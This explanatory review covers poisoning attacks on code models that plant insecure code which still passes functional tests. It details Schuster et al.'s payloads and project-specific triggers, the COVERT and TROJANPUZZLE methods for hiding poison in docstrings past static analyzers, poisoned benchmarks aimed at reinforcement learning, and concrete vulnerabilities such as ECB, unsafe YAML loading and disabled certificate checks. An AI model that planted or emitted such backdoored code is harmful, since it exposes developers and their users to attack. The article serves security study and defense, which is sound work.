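# Poisoning code models toward insecure code that still passes functional tests

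## Code that works and is still insecure

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Programmers use code models through products like GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type, and Claude Code, which can take on a whole task described in plain English. The usual check on the code is a functional test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its output with the expected output. Functional tests are poor at finding programs that work but are open to attack, such as one that encrypts and decrypts a customer's records correctly but reveals which records are alike.

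Code models produce flaws of this kind on their own, but an attacker can also plant them by getting material into a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. In an early demonstration, *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding files to the training data of code-completion models could make them recommend outdated encryption settings. Much of the later work also poisons material that the model learns to imitate. Companies now also train code models on tasks, with test results as the reward, and it is much less clear how far the findings carry over to that kind of training.

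### How a code model is made, and where an outsider can reach it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that some continuations become more likely and others less. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the stages of training a code model, three of which matter here.

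In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large amount of text and code, much of it from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers publish their projects in folders called repositories. The model learns to predict each next token of this material, without labels showing which code is good.

Anyone can publish a repository, so an outsider can contribute at this stage without breaking into anything. Developers often choose repositories by their stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Online services sold stars, and Schuster and colleagues found that 600 were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000 in a 2020 archive. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, notes that some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and change what they serve. Nobody runs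 the code in a corpus this large, and a model can learn a pattern even from a file that doesn't work.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably do what a user requests. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. The model learns to reproduce those answers. The examples may come from many human contributors or from a public collection. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosted over 100,000 datasets at the time. An outsider who gets an answer containing insecure code into such a collection gives the model a direct example to copy.

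In reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks without answers. The model writes its own programs, a verifier (for code, usually a suite of functional tests) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring programs more probable. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a machine can check the programs. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each program's score with the scores of others written for the same task. An outsider has no answers to poison, but might be able to poison the tasks or tests, which developers may take from public sources.

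Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, describe how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker publishes a benchmark (a set of tasks with tests to score them) and waits for somebody to adopt it, or circulates an altered copy of a well-known one. They targeted coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools in response to benchmark results, while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. It is reasonable to infer from their work that the same attack could work in RLVR, where the weights do change, but they did not test this.

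An attacker with more access can tamper with the weights or the training process instead of the data, for instance by controlling the training server. This is called model poisoning. It requires access inside the supply chain, whereas data poisoning only requires a developer to collect data the attacker has published.

### Four programs that pass their tests

A functional test suite is a finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with expected results y₁, …, yₙ. A program P passes if P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. If a secure program P and an insecure program Q both pass, they receive the same score, and nothing computed from that score can distinguish them. Security concerns what the suite doesn't check, including inputs that an attacker picks, conditions that an attacker arranges, and features of the output that no test examines. Four textbook cases show how easily a sensible-looking suite leaves these out.

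Encryption is the purest of them, since no attacker has to touch the program at all. AES, the standard cipher for protecting data with a secret key, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a byte holds roughly one character. Longer messages need a rule for applying the cipher to many blocks, called a mode. The simplest is ECB (Electronic Codebook), which encrypts every block separately with the same key K:

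Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is a block of the original message and Cᵢ the corresponding block of ciphertext, the scrambled result. The natural functional test encrypts a message, decrypts the ciphertext and checks that the original comes back. With ECB it always does.

But E_K is a fixed function, so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks. Different blocks always produce different ciphertext, because decryption has to be possible. Suppose the 16 characters STATUS: APPROVED fill one block in each of two customers' records. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted records sees the same 16 bytes in both and learns, without the key, that the two customers have the same status. NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022) describes this property and notes that using ECB to encrypt confidential data counts as a severe vulnerability in the US National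 Vulnerability Database. NIST has since decided to revise its standard to approve ECB only for uses that its guidance specifically allows.

The test that catches ECB needs nothing more than a closer look at the output. Encrypt 32 bytes made of one 16-byte block repeated, and require that no two blocks of the result be equal. CBC (Cipher Block Chaining), a common alternative, passes, because it combines each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting:

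Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁),

where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit and C₀ is a starting value that should be unpredictable and fresh for each message.

A CBC program that reuses one starting value for every message would also pass the repeated-block test, but it would still be flawed, since equal messages would give equal ciphertexts. Catching this flaw requires encrypting the same message twice and checking that the results differ. A reviewer of Schuster and colleagues' paper found this mistake in a music-downloading tool that the team had chosen as a case study. Because properly encrypted ciphertext changes every time, a tester can't compare it with one expected value without first fixing the starting value, so people tend to use the more forgiving round-trip check.

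Many programs read their settings from files in YAML, a plain-text format, and Python programmers usually do so with a library named PyYAML. Its function yaml.load can build any kind of Python object that a file describes, while yaml.safe_load builds only simple ones such as numbers and lists. Both return the same object for a harmless file with a server name and a port number, so a functional test passes both. But if an attacker supplies the file, yaml.load can run code of the attacker's choice while building the objects in it. Astral's *unsafe-yaml-load (S506)*, a rule in a tool that scans Python code for known mistakes, flags yaml.load for this reason. PyYAML's maintainers had documented the danger from the start. After a vulnerability report in 2017, they judged it unfeasible to make the safe behavior the default, because safe_load handles only a subset of YAML and too much existing software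 depended on the rest.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, has the same weakness, and several machine learning file formats depend on it. Pickle's documentation, as quoted by the software news site LWN, warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." For a YAML loader, the missing test supplies a file that would have a harmless effect if loaded unsafely, such as creating an empty marker file on disk. The test requires that loading fail and no marker appear. For pickle, the usual remedy is to refuse files from untrusted sources, so the test checks that the code refuses them.

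The third example is a small file server that takes a name and returns the file of that name from a public folder. The shortest program that does this joins the name to the folder's location and opens whatever is there. It returns the right file for report.pdf. But in a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a name that starts with enough of them can reach private files outside the public folder. This flaw is called path traversal. To catch it, a tester puts a file just outside the public folder, requests it with a name that starts with those dots, and checks that the server refuses. A thorough tester also tries a full path from the top of the disk, because a check that only searches for dots would let it through.

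The secure versions of the loader and the file server reject hostile input that the insecure versions accept. A test suite made only of benign inputs never tests for that rejection. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports a similar case in which Kimi-2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote three programs to reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, but 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attacks against them succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the protocol notes listed the overlap rule. Under another experimental condition, the same model included the check, and 0, 2 and 0 of nine attacks succeeded. These are small numbers from one model and one protocol, but the researchers read the code and confirmed that the missing check was the cause.

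Code that fetches a web page over HTTPS can be insecure even when its input is harmless. An HTTPS server presents a certificate, a document in which a trusted authority vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular site. Python's standard tools verify it by default. Roesner and Kohno show a safe fetching function next to an unsafe one that differs only in creating and passing a setting that turns verification off. When nobody tampers with the network, the unsafe version returns the right page. But someone who controls the network, such as the operator of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, can pose as the site and read and alter everything that passes. The flaw shows only in a hostile environment, so a test has to create one by setting up a server whose certificate no trusted authority has signed and checking that the fetch fails.

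If the test instead requires the fetch from the same server to succeed, only a program with certificate verification turned off can pass. Roesner and Kohno designed their poisoned benchmark on certificates this way, so it rewards insecure code, whereas an ordinary suite scores the secure and insecure programs equally.

None of the extra tests is hard to write, but tests of input take more effort than tests of output, and tests of the environment take the most. The encryption test uses data that the program produces anyway. For the loader, the file server and HTTPS, the tester has to think of the attack, and the HTTPS test also requires a fake server. Running a static analyzer, a tool that looks for flaws in code without executing it, takes less effort than writing these tests. ECB mode, unsafe loading and a disabled certificate check each appear as a recognizable line in the source, but a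 missing path check is harder to detect because there is no such line to match. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyzer CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

Security tests are not enough on their own either, because a program that does nothing passes all of them. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a less obvious case in which a model's code blocked dangerous characters in a web request's language setting but also rejected any request that listed more than one language. Careful studies therefore report a secure-and-correct rate, the share of programs that pass both functional and security tests.

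### Planted flaws and ordinary ones

Researchers use poisoning terms inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found, for example, that "stealthiness" sometimes means that a poison is hard to detect and sometimes that the attacker changed only a small part of the data. Here, data poisoning means changing part of a model's training material so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The payload is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write, which Schuster and colleagues call the "bait". The trigger is the context in which the poisoned model shows the planted behavior, and a backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when its trigger is present.

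The terms come largely from image recognition. In the classic attack, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the trained model misclassified any picture with the patch on it. To use such a backdoor, an attacker has to get the patch into the picture. An attacker on a code model usually cannot edit the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something that a programmer types anyway, such as the beginning of a line that selects an encryption mode. The attacker can also target a single project. Schuster and colleagues tied their payloads to features of one project, such as a characteristic comment at the top of its files, so that the model gave the insecure suggestion inside that project and safer ones elsewhere.

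A payload also has to look plausible to the programmer who reads it. One such payload was SSLv3, a broken version of the protocol that secures web connections. Its name is easily confused with SSLv23, which was Python's most common correct setting at the time and stands for newer, safer versions.

Models can learn insecure patterns without any attacker, because programmers have been publishing insecure code for decades. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that models trained on open-source code learn both its secure and insecure habits. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews a study that recreated situations in which human developers had once introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix. The way people state and score tasks also contributes. Iha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape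 of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, observe that the training objective rewards code that runs and satisfies the literal request, which usually doesn't mention security. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, 29.2% of the functionally correct programs from four open-weight models failed a security check.

Tests can make code less secure even when nobody intends harm. *When Talk Isn't Code* reports that attacks on web-server code written by the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% of the time in one condition where it had tests and passed them all. In a third condition, the rate was again 25%. When the model repaired its code to pass the tests, it could introduce new weaknesses in the parts it repaired. The model's weights were fixed throughout, so the result is not evidence about training.

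A single line of insecure code is not enough to tell whether somebody planted it. Before any attack, the completion model of Schuster and colleagues already gave ECB a probability of 3.8% at one point in a real project, second to CBC at 91.7%. That was ordinary insecurity, inherited from public code. Their poisoning moved ECB into first place at the same spot, but a programmer who accepted the suggestion would have had the same flaw either way. Ordinary flaws roughly follow the habits of the public code and reach every user, while planted ones appear where the attacker chose, possibly only in one company's files. To establish that a flaw was planted, an investigator would want to find the poisoned files or compare the model with the same model trained without them. Researchers who did the poisoning themselves have that second model, but a company that suspects its own model generally does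 not.

The model's general performance won't reveal the attack either. NIST distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model overall, which developers can usually detect from its standard performance metrics, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which changes its behavior in only a few cases. Fendley and colleagues list "clean performance", meaning that the poisoned model does about as well as the original on ordinary inputs, among the attacker's measures of success. Schuster and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of cases in which the programmer's actual choice was among the model's top five suggestions. In their three case studies, accuracy on ordinary code was 92.6% before the attack, between 91.1% and 91.6% after attacks aimed at a single project, and between 92.1% and 92.4% after attacks aimed at all users. The poisoned models therefore stayed useful for completing code, but the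 study didn't test whether whole programs still work.

A poisoned code model can also keep its score when the evaluation contains the trigger, because insecure code can still pass functional tests. A model that answers a request for encryption with ECB passes the round-trip test, so its score stays the same however often the trigger appears, provided that the payload works and the suite has no test like the ones above. By contrast, an image model that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker gives a wrong answer, so an evaluation that included stickers would expose the backdoor. In fine-tuning, the code model's score misleads only the people who evaluate the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the score also steers training, so the model is not penalized for flaws that the tests miss.

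## Experiments that poison the training data of code completion models

In 2020, code completion tools did much less than current coding assistants. Products such as Deep TabNine and Microsoft's IntelliCode showed programmers a short list of likely next words to choose from. Schuster and colleagues built two systems of this kind and poisoned both. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award in 2021 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

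One system was the team's own version of Pythia, the design Microsoft had used in IntelliCode. Pythia is an LSTM, an older type of neural network than the transformers behind today's language models. It reads a program as a syntax tree, without the comments, and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot. The other system was GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer with over 100 million parameters. It reads code as plain text, including comments, and can predict any token.

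Both models are small and old. Each took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card, and the team used them to fill in one choice at a time, not to write programs. The training data came from a 2020 archive of GitHub. After some filtering, the team took the 3,400 Python repositories with the most stars and used 2,800 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

### Three payloads and a few thousand files

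The team's three payloads were ECB mode, the outdated SSLv3 protocol, and a low iteration count in password-based encryption.

Because people choose guessable passwords, a program that encrypts a file with a password derives the key by running the password through a one-way scrambling function many times. A thief guessing the password has to repeat the whole computation for every guess, so n iterations make each guess take about n times as long. Schuster and colleagues took 1,000 iterations as the minimum, based on 2010 NIST guidance. A program that uses a single iteration still passes a test that encrypts a file and decrypts it again, but a thief can try passwords a thousand times faster than with 1,000 iterations.

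The attack works because both models learn by predicting what comes next in the files they train on. Training lowers the total

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the t-th token of the training text and p is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that the start of a line that selects an encryption mode appears Nₛ times with a secure ending and Nₚ times with the payload, and that the model has no way to tell the two groups apart. If the model gives the payload a probability of q, these lines add

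−Nₛ log(1 − q) − Nₚ log q

to the total. This is smallest at q = Nₚ / (Nₛ + Nₚ), the proportion of payloads among the examples.

The attacker therefore has to outnumber only the secure examples of one particular choice, which is much easier than outnumbering the whole corpus. Schuster and colleagues report that only 2% of the repositories in their training corpus, about 56, contain code that selects a mode for AES. For most attacks they wrote 800 files with the payload. The formula is only a sketch, because a neural network also generalizes from similar lines instead of just counting examples. But it makes it less surprising that a few hundred files can change what a model trained on thousands of repositories suggests.

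The poison files were ordinary files from popular repositories with one or more lines added. Some attacks also needed 800 files in which the same choice was completed securely, and some needed 800 more that used other features of the same library, to keep the model accurate on those features. A poisoning set held between 800 and 2,400 files, except in the targeted data-poisoning attack on GPT-2, which used 6,000.

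### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

The team delivered these files in two ways. For data poisoning, they added the files to the training corpus and trained a model on the mixture, as would happen if a developer unknowingly collected the attacker's repositories. For model poisoning, they fine-tuned a finished model on the poison files alone. Schuster and colleagues note that model poisoning may go unnoticed because software companies can usually trace each line of source code to its author but rarely keep a similar history for a model's weights.

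Model poisoning is the stronger attack because clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The figures in the paper's introduction are for this attack, which raised ECB suggestions from 0% to 100% across all repositories and from 0% to 73% in one chosen repository. An outsider who can only publish code has to rely on data poisoning, and those results appear later in the paper and are weaker in some cases.

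The targeted variant relies on text that appears in most of one project's files and hardly anywhere else. In one project, a single line with the author's email address appeared in 92% of the files. The poisoning set uses the payload where such text is present and a secure choice where it is absent. Three such features were enough to cover more than half of the files in about half of the larger repositories that the team examined, or in 60% of those repositories if comments counted.

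The team inserted lines that call for the security choice at random places in real files from the test repositories, then checked how often the payload was the model's top suggestion. They tested attacks aimed at everyone on samples drawn from 1,500 files, and targeted model-poisoning attacks on ten repositories. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

| Share of test files where the payload is GPT-2's top suggestion | ECB mode | SSLv3 | Few iterations |
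|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Data poisoning aimed at everyone | 100.0% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| Model poisoning aimed at everyone | 100.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Data poisoning aimed at one repository, inside it | 49.5% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Data poisoning aimed at one repository, elsewhere | 22.0% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| Model poisoning aimed at one repository, inside it | 73.6% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
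| Model poisoning aimed at one repository, elsewhere | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

When the attack targeted all users, poisoning the training data worked nearly as well as poisoning the model directly. The team trained a single model on one corpus containing the poison files for all three payloads, so one corpus can contain several attacks at once. After data poisoning, the model ranked the low iteration count first in 77.4% of files but gave it an average probability of only 24.5%. For ECB the average was 88.2%. Completion tools of the time typically displayed this probability next to the suggestion, so it could affect whether a programmer accepted it.

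Data poisoning was much worse than model poisoning at limiting the attack to one target. The payload also became the top suggestion in roughly a quarter of files outside the chosen repository, up from less than 4% before the attack. This defeats much of the purpose of a targeted attack, since each unintended victim might notice it. With model poisoning, the payload usually became rarer outside the target than it had been before. The data-poisoning figures come from only nine repositories with one payload each, so every targeted percentage is an average over three repositories.

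Pythia was harder to poison with ECB. Data poisoning aimed at everyone never made ECB its top suggestion, although it raised the share of files with ECB among the top five from 72.8% to 91.8%. The same kind of attack made SSLv3 the top suggestion 39.5% of the time. The SSLv3 attack aimed at single repositories reached 96.7% inside them and 11.7% elsewhere, better than the GPT-2 attack on both counts. The experiments covered only two models, three payloads and a handful of repositories, so they can't show which of these differences would appear again.

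### What happened to the rest of the model

Data poisoning left the models' general accuracy almost unchanged. On the top-five measure, clean GPT-2 scored 92.7% and the versions trained on poisoned data scored 92.6% to 92.9%. Clean Pythia scored 88.5% and its poisoned versions scored 88.5% to 88.8%. Model poisoning lowered accuracy slightly. GPT-2 fell to about 92% in most cases and 91.1% in the worst, and Pythia fell to between 87.6% and 88% in most cases and 86.5% in the worst.

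The damage was larger near the trigger. The team tested how well the data-poisoned models completed references to features of the encryption and SSL libraries that the attacker was not targeting. The share of correct top suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for the encryption library and from 41% to 29% for the SSL library. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, it fell from 21% to 0%. A developer who tested a model on these libraries separately might have noticed a problem, but the drop barely changes the average score on a benchmark that covers all kinds of code.

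The team discarded any poison file that Python could not parse, because a broken file in a training corpus would be easy to spot. The files did not have to run, so the team accepted that a line inserted into an unrelated file would often refer to things that don't exist there. The model learns from such files anyway, because L depends only on which token comes next.

Under RLVR, the attacker loses this freedom because the verifier runs the code. Training can reinforce an insecure pattern only if the code containing it works, a requirement that Schuster and colleagues did not have to meet.

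### Hiding the payload from static analyzers

The files in this attack contained the insecure payload in plain view, so a developer could find them with a static analyzer and discard them before training. In *TROJANPUZZLE* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues tried to fix this weakness. They published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

They first confirmed the weakness. One of their test flaws concerns Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Flask programs usually insert text, such as a visitor's name, into a page template with a standard function that neutralizes any HTML code in the text. The payload instead uses a lower-level call that doesn't. The page looks the same for a visitor with an ordinary name, but an attacker can submit a name containing a script, which then runs in the browsers of other people who view the page. Semgrep, a static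 analyzer with a public collection of rules, already had a rule for this call, and it caught every poison file from the plain attack.

This test covered only one of the study's four flaws, and that flaw is relatively easy to detect because the insecure call is a recognizable piece of text. Still, the result shows that a free tool with an existing rule could have removed the attack from the training data, even though the attack had just been shown to work on code models.

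Aghakhani and colleagues' first attack, COVERT, puts the poison in docstrings, the blocks of text in a Python file that document what functions do. Static analyzers skip docstrings because Python doesn't execute them. But a language model learns to predict every token in the file, and a docstring token counts as much in the loss L as a token of live code. COVERT places an entire poisoned example in the docstring, including the surrounding code, and the model then repeats the insecure pattern when a programmer writes real code in the same context.

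A defender can still catch COVERT by searching the full text of each file for the payload, which is there verbatim. TROJANPUZZLE, the team's second attack, leaves out part of the payload and relies on the ability of transformers to copy a word from one place in a text to another. Each poison example has the same random word in the gap in the payload and in a harmless line that programmers doing this kind of task tend to have in their files anyway. The word differs from copy to copy, so no copy contains the real payload, but the model learns to fill the gap with whatever word is in the harmless line. When a victim's file has the real word in that line, the model copies it into the gap and writes the complete payload.

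The attack therefore works only if the victim's file contains the harmless line, including the missing word, before the point where the model makes its suggestion. The team found that this condition held in 98.07% of the relevant public code files for the template flaw, 91.88% for unsafe YAML loading, 87.5% for path traversal and 37.35% for SQL injection. Where no common line contains a usable word, an attacker can't use this method.

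### Success with ten attempts and with fifty

The experiments used CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, in sizes of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. These models are also small by current standards. Schuster and colleagues had looked only at a single choice, but the CodeGen models could complete several lines at a time, so the payload could be longer than one token.

The four flaws were the template flaw, SQL injection, and two that the previous section explained, unsafe YAML loading and path traversal. In SQL injection, an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Programmers normally guard against this by writing a placeholder where the user's input belongs. The database driver then replaces the placeholder with the input in quotation marks, so the database treats it as plain text. The payload puts a second pair of quotation marks around the placeholder. The two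 pairs cancel each other, and the input ends up outside the quotes, where the database reads it as part of the command. In the team's example, a request to remove one address from a mailing list could delete the whole list.

For each flaw, the team made 160 poison files by producing 16 copies of each of ten real files. They mixed these with randomly chosen clean files to get a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, 0.2% of which were poison. For a fair comparison, the plain attack and COVERT also used 16 copies of ten files, although these copies were identical. The team acknowledges that an attacker with more varied files might do better, so the results may understate how well both methods work.

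They trained for three epochs (passes through the fine-tuning set) and tested the model after each. For each flaw, they held out 40 real files containing the secure code, cut off each file just before that code, and let the model continue. They collected 50 continuations at each of three settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and reported the setting with the highest success. An attack with ten attempts succeeded on a file if any of the first ten continuations contained the payload.

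These are the attack success rates for the 350-million-parameter model, averaged over the four flaws and the three epochs:

| Attack | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 38.54% |

COVERT, which moves the poison out of the live code, did about as well as the plain attack. TROJANPUZZLE succeeded about half as often with ten attempts. The team expected this because the model had to learn a rule for assembling the payload instead of the payload itself.

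The number of attempts matters a great deal for reading these figures. If every continuation had the same independent probability p of containing the payload, then 41.88% with ten attempts would mean

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.4188,

which gives p ≈ 5.3%. The same p would give a success rate of about 93% with fifty attempts, but the plain attack reached only 56.88%. The assumption is therefore badly wrong, and the likely reason is that the attack works readily on some files and some flaws and hardly at all on others. Most programmers also don't look at ten suggestions, let alone fifty. The figures measure whether the payload is within the model's reach, and the chance that a programmer would meet it in a single suggestion is lower.

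Even before fine-tuning, the model sometimes produced the insecure payloads. With ten attempts per file, it did so in 12.5% of the test files for path traversal and 2.5% (one file in 40) for SQL injection, but never for the template or YAML flaws. The average over the four flaws was 3.75%, so the plain attack raised the rate about elevenfold. This comparison is slightly off because the baseline model had seen none of the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files would be a better control, but the team used one only to measure general quality.

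### How much poison, how much training

Doubling the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poison files halved the share of poison to 0.1%. Even so, the success rates with ten attempts barely changed for TROJANPUZZLE (20.0%) and fell only modestly for the plain attack (36.25%) and COVERT (34.79%). For path traversal, the team also tested 240,000 files, or 0.067% poison, and saw no significant difference. They attribute this to large models' ability to memorize rare examples.

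The earlier counting argument supports the same conclusion. The team searched about two fifths of the data for examples and found only 88 files that used the secure function for serving files. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 240,000 files would contain roughly 90 of them, still fewer than the 160 poison files. So diluting the poison with general code does little good if hardly any of that code involves the choice under attack.

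The template flaw was the hardest to plant. The team attributes this to the rarity of the payload, which occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, whereas the payloads for path traversal and YAML loading occurred 504 and 87 times. They suspect that the base model had seen similarly few examples in its own training. If so, poisoning is easier when programmers often make the mistake in public code, because the attacker only has to strengthen a tendency the model already has. The flaw might also have been harder to plant because the secure template function is very common, appearing in 1,345 files in the searched part of the data. But the secure YAML function appeared in 862 files, and YAML loading was still among the easiest to attack, which favors the team's explanation.

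More training weakened the attacks, contrary to what the team expected from earlier work on images. After the third epoch, success with ten attempts had fallen to 36.88% for the plain attack, 36.25% for COVERT and 16.88% for TROJANPUZZLE. In the path traversal trial, the team trained for ten epochs. Between the second and tenth epochs, the rate fell from 72.5% to 45% for the plain attack, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TROJANPUZZLE. The team did not test an explanation for the decline. Since general performance did not improve after the second epoch, a developer would have had little reason to train longer.

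On the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average rates with ten attempts were slightly lower, at 35.42%, 34.58% and 18.54%. Only TROJANPUZZLE did better on the larger model after the first epoch, reaching 26.88% against 18.13% on the smaller one. A larger model may learn the copying rule faster, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that. With results for only two sizes, both far below those of current models, it is hard to judge how well the attacks would work today.

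Aghakhani and colleagues also tried the targeted idea from the earlier study, adding one developer's signature line to the poison files for path traversal. With fifty attempts, the attacks succeeded on about 81% of the test files after the first epoch. They reported success only on prompts that carried the signature and gave no rate for other developers' files. That rate would be useful because the data-poisoned GPT-2 models had spread their payloads so widely.

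Fendley and colleagues call the docstring attacks "highly effective". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but were concerned that TROJANPUZZLE does not work for arbitrary vulnerabilities and that its limited success rate makes it less practical. They had asked for an example of improper input validation, a broad class of flaw in which a program fails to check the data it receives, but the TROJANPUZZLE team had none. The team attributed this to their decision to use only real code from public repositories, where they had found no suitable context, rather than to the method itself.

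The reviewers' point about the success rate seems fair for TROJANPUZZLE but is weaker for COVERT, which matched the plain attack's success rate and still escaped the analyzer. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later attack, CodeBreaker, that also resisted strong vulnerability detection, both in the poisoned training data and in the code the model generated.

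### Whether the poisoned program works

Both studies measured whether the payload appeared, but neither ran the programs that contained it. Schuster and colleagues evaluated single suggestions in files where the line that prompted the suggestion had been inserted at a random position, so there was no working program to test. Aghakhani and colleagues used real files as prompts, but they searched the continuations for the payload and did not check the quality of the rest of the function.

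The team ran HumanEval, a functional benchmark of 164 short Python problems with tests, to check that poisoning had not ruined the models. With fifty attempts per problem, the smaller model solved 14.59% before any fine-tuning, 17.68% after three epochs on clean data, and 14.63% on average after three epochs on poisoned data. The larger model solved 31.71% after clean fine-tuning and between 34.30% and 34.76% after the three attacks. Poisoning did no clear harm, but these models rarely wrote a correct function even without it.

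HumanEval also uses different prompts from the ones used to measure the attack. Its problems are small self-contained functions that don't involve web pages or databases. The study measured functional correctness on prompts without a trigger and payload rates on prompts without tests, so it doesn't show how many of the continuations containing the payload would also have passed a functional test.

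Some payloads might not pass functional tests. The insecure calls for templates, YAML files and file serving can replace the secure ones and return the same result for ordinary input. But if the second pair of quotation marks in the SQL payload leaves an attacker's input outside the quotes, it does the same to an ordinary email address, and the database would normally reject the resulting query as a syntax error. A single test with a realistic address should expose the mistake. The SSLv3 payload has a milder version of this problem, because a program that allows only SSLv3 can connect only to servers that still accept it.

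Whether the code worked made little difference to these attacks, but it determines whether a payload could survive training that rewards passing tests. Counting how often the payload appears doesn't measure whether the code works.

*LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025) poisoned the feedback that users give on a model's answers, which is used at a later stage of training than the two earlier studies targeted. It reports that the model came to favor code with certificate checks turned off in 53% of multiple-choice questions, each of which offered one secure and one insecure implementation. Both implementations met the general functional specification. The model chose between them and did not write either.

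## Experiments on models that write whole programs, and on later training

The models in the previous experiments completed a line or a few lines of an existing file. Programmers now often describe what they want in English and get back a whole function or program, so a payload has to fit into code that works as a whole. Developers also seldom release a model right after the training stage that included an outsider's files. They usually fine-tune it further, train it on people's preferences between answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, so a planted habit affects users only if it survives these later stages.

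### Insecure answers to requests in English

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned models that translate English descriptions into Python code. The training data paired each description with code that implements it. To poison a pair, the team kept the description and replaced the code with an insecure version meant to do the same job. In one example, the code sets up an encrypted connection, and the poisoned version changes two words, which turns off the checks on the server's name and certificate.

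The model learns to answer a certain kind of request insecurely, and an ordinary user triggers the attack by making such a request. The attacker doesn't add any special phrase to the descriptions.

The team took 24 kinds of flaw from public lists of common weaknesses and sorted them into three groups. Thirteen involve unchecked input, as in SQL injection and path traversal. Four are insecure configurations, such as a skipped certificate check. The other seven concern data protection and include weak encryption and unsafe loading of stored objects.

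The team assembled a small dataset of 823 descriptions with code from two existing collections for testing the security of AI-written code. 255 of the code snippets were insecure, and the team wrote a secure counterpart for each, so the clean training data contained only secure code. They set aside 100 descriptions for testing, 33 or 34 from each group of flaws. Each experiment poisoned one group by replacing 5 to 40 secure snippets with insecure ones, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training set.

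They tested three models. Seq2Seq is an LSTM that learned from this data alone. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ are transformers that other researchers had already pretrained on large amounts of code. The version of CodeT5+ had 220 million parameters, fewer than the smaller CodeGen model in the docstring attacks. With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the training set, the attack success rates were as follows:

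| Model | No poison | Unchecked input | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0% | 8.82% | 9.10% | 6.06% |
| CodeBERT | 0% | 11.76% | 27.27% | 33.33% |
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 41.20% | 36.36% | 33.33% |

Each model gave one answer per description, so repeated attempts didn't raise these rates as they did in the work of Aghakhani and colleagues. Several team members read every answer, because static analyzers need complete code and the answers were often fragments. With only 34 test descriptions, one answer changes a rate by about three percentage points. The highest rate in the table, 41.20%, is 14 insecure answers out of 34.

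The starting rate of 0% comes from models fine-tuned only on secure code. Models fine-tuned on ordinary public code would start from a higher rate, and a real attack would add less to it.

Every five additional poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate on the two pretrained models by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The highest success rate was about 81%, with less than 6% of the data poisoned. Averaged over all amounts of poison and all flaws, the rate was 37.4% for CodeT5+, 24.2% for CodeBERT and 9.9% for Seq2Seq. Data-protection flaws were the easiest to plant, at 28.5%, and unchecked input was the hardest, at 18.9%. The team attributes the difference to length, since a data-protection flaw may change only a function name or a number, while code with unchecked input takes more tokens.

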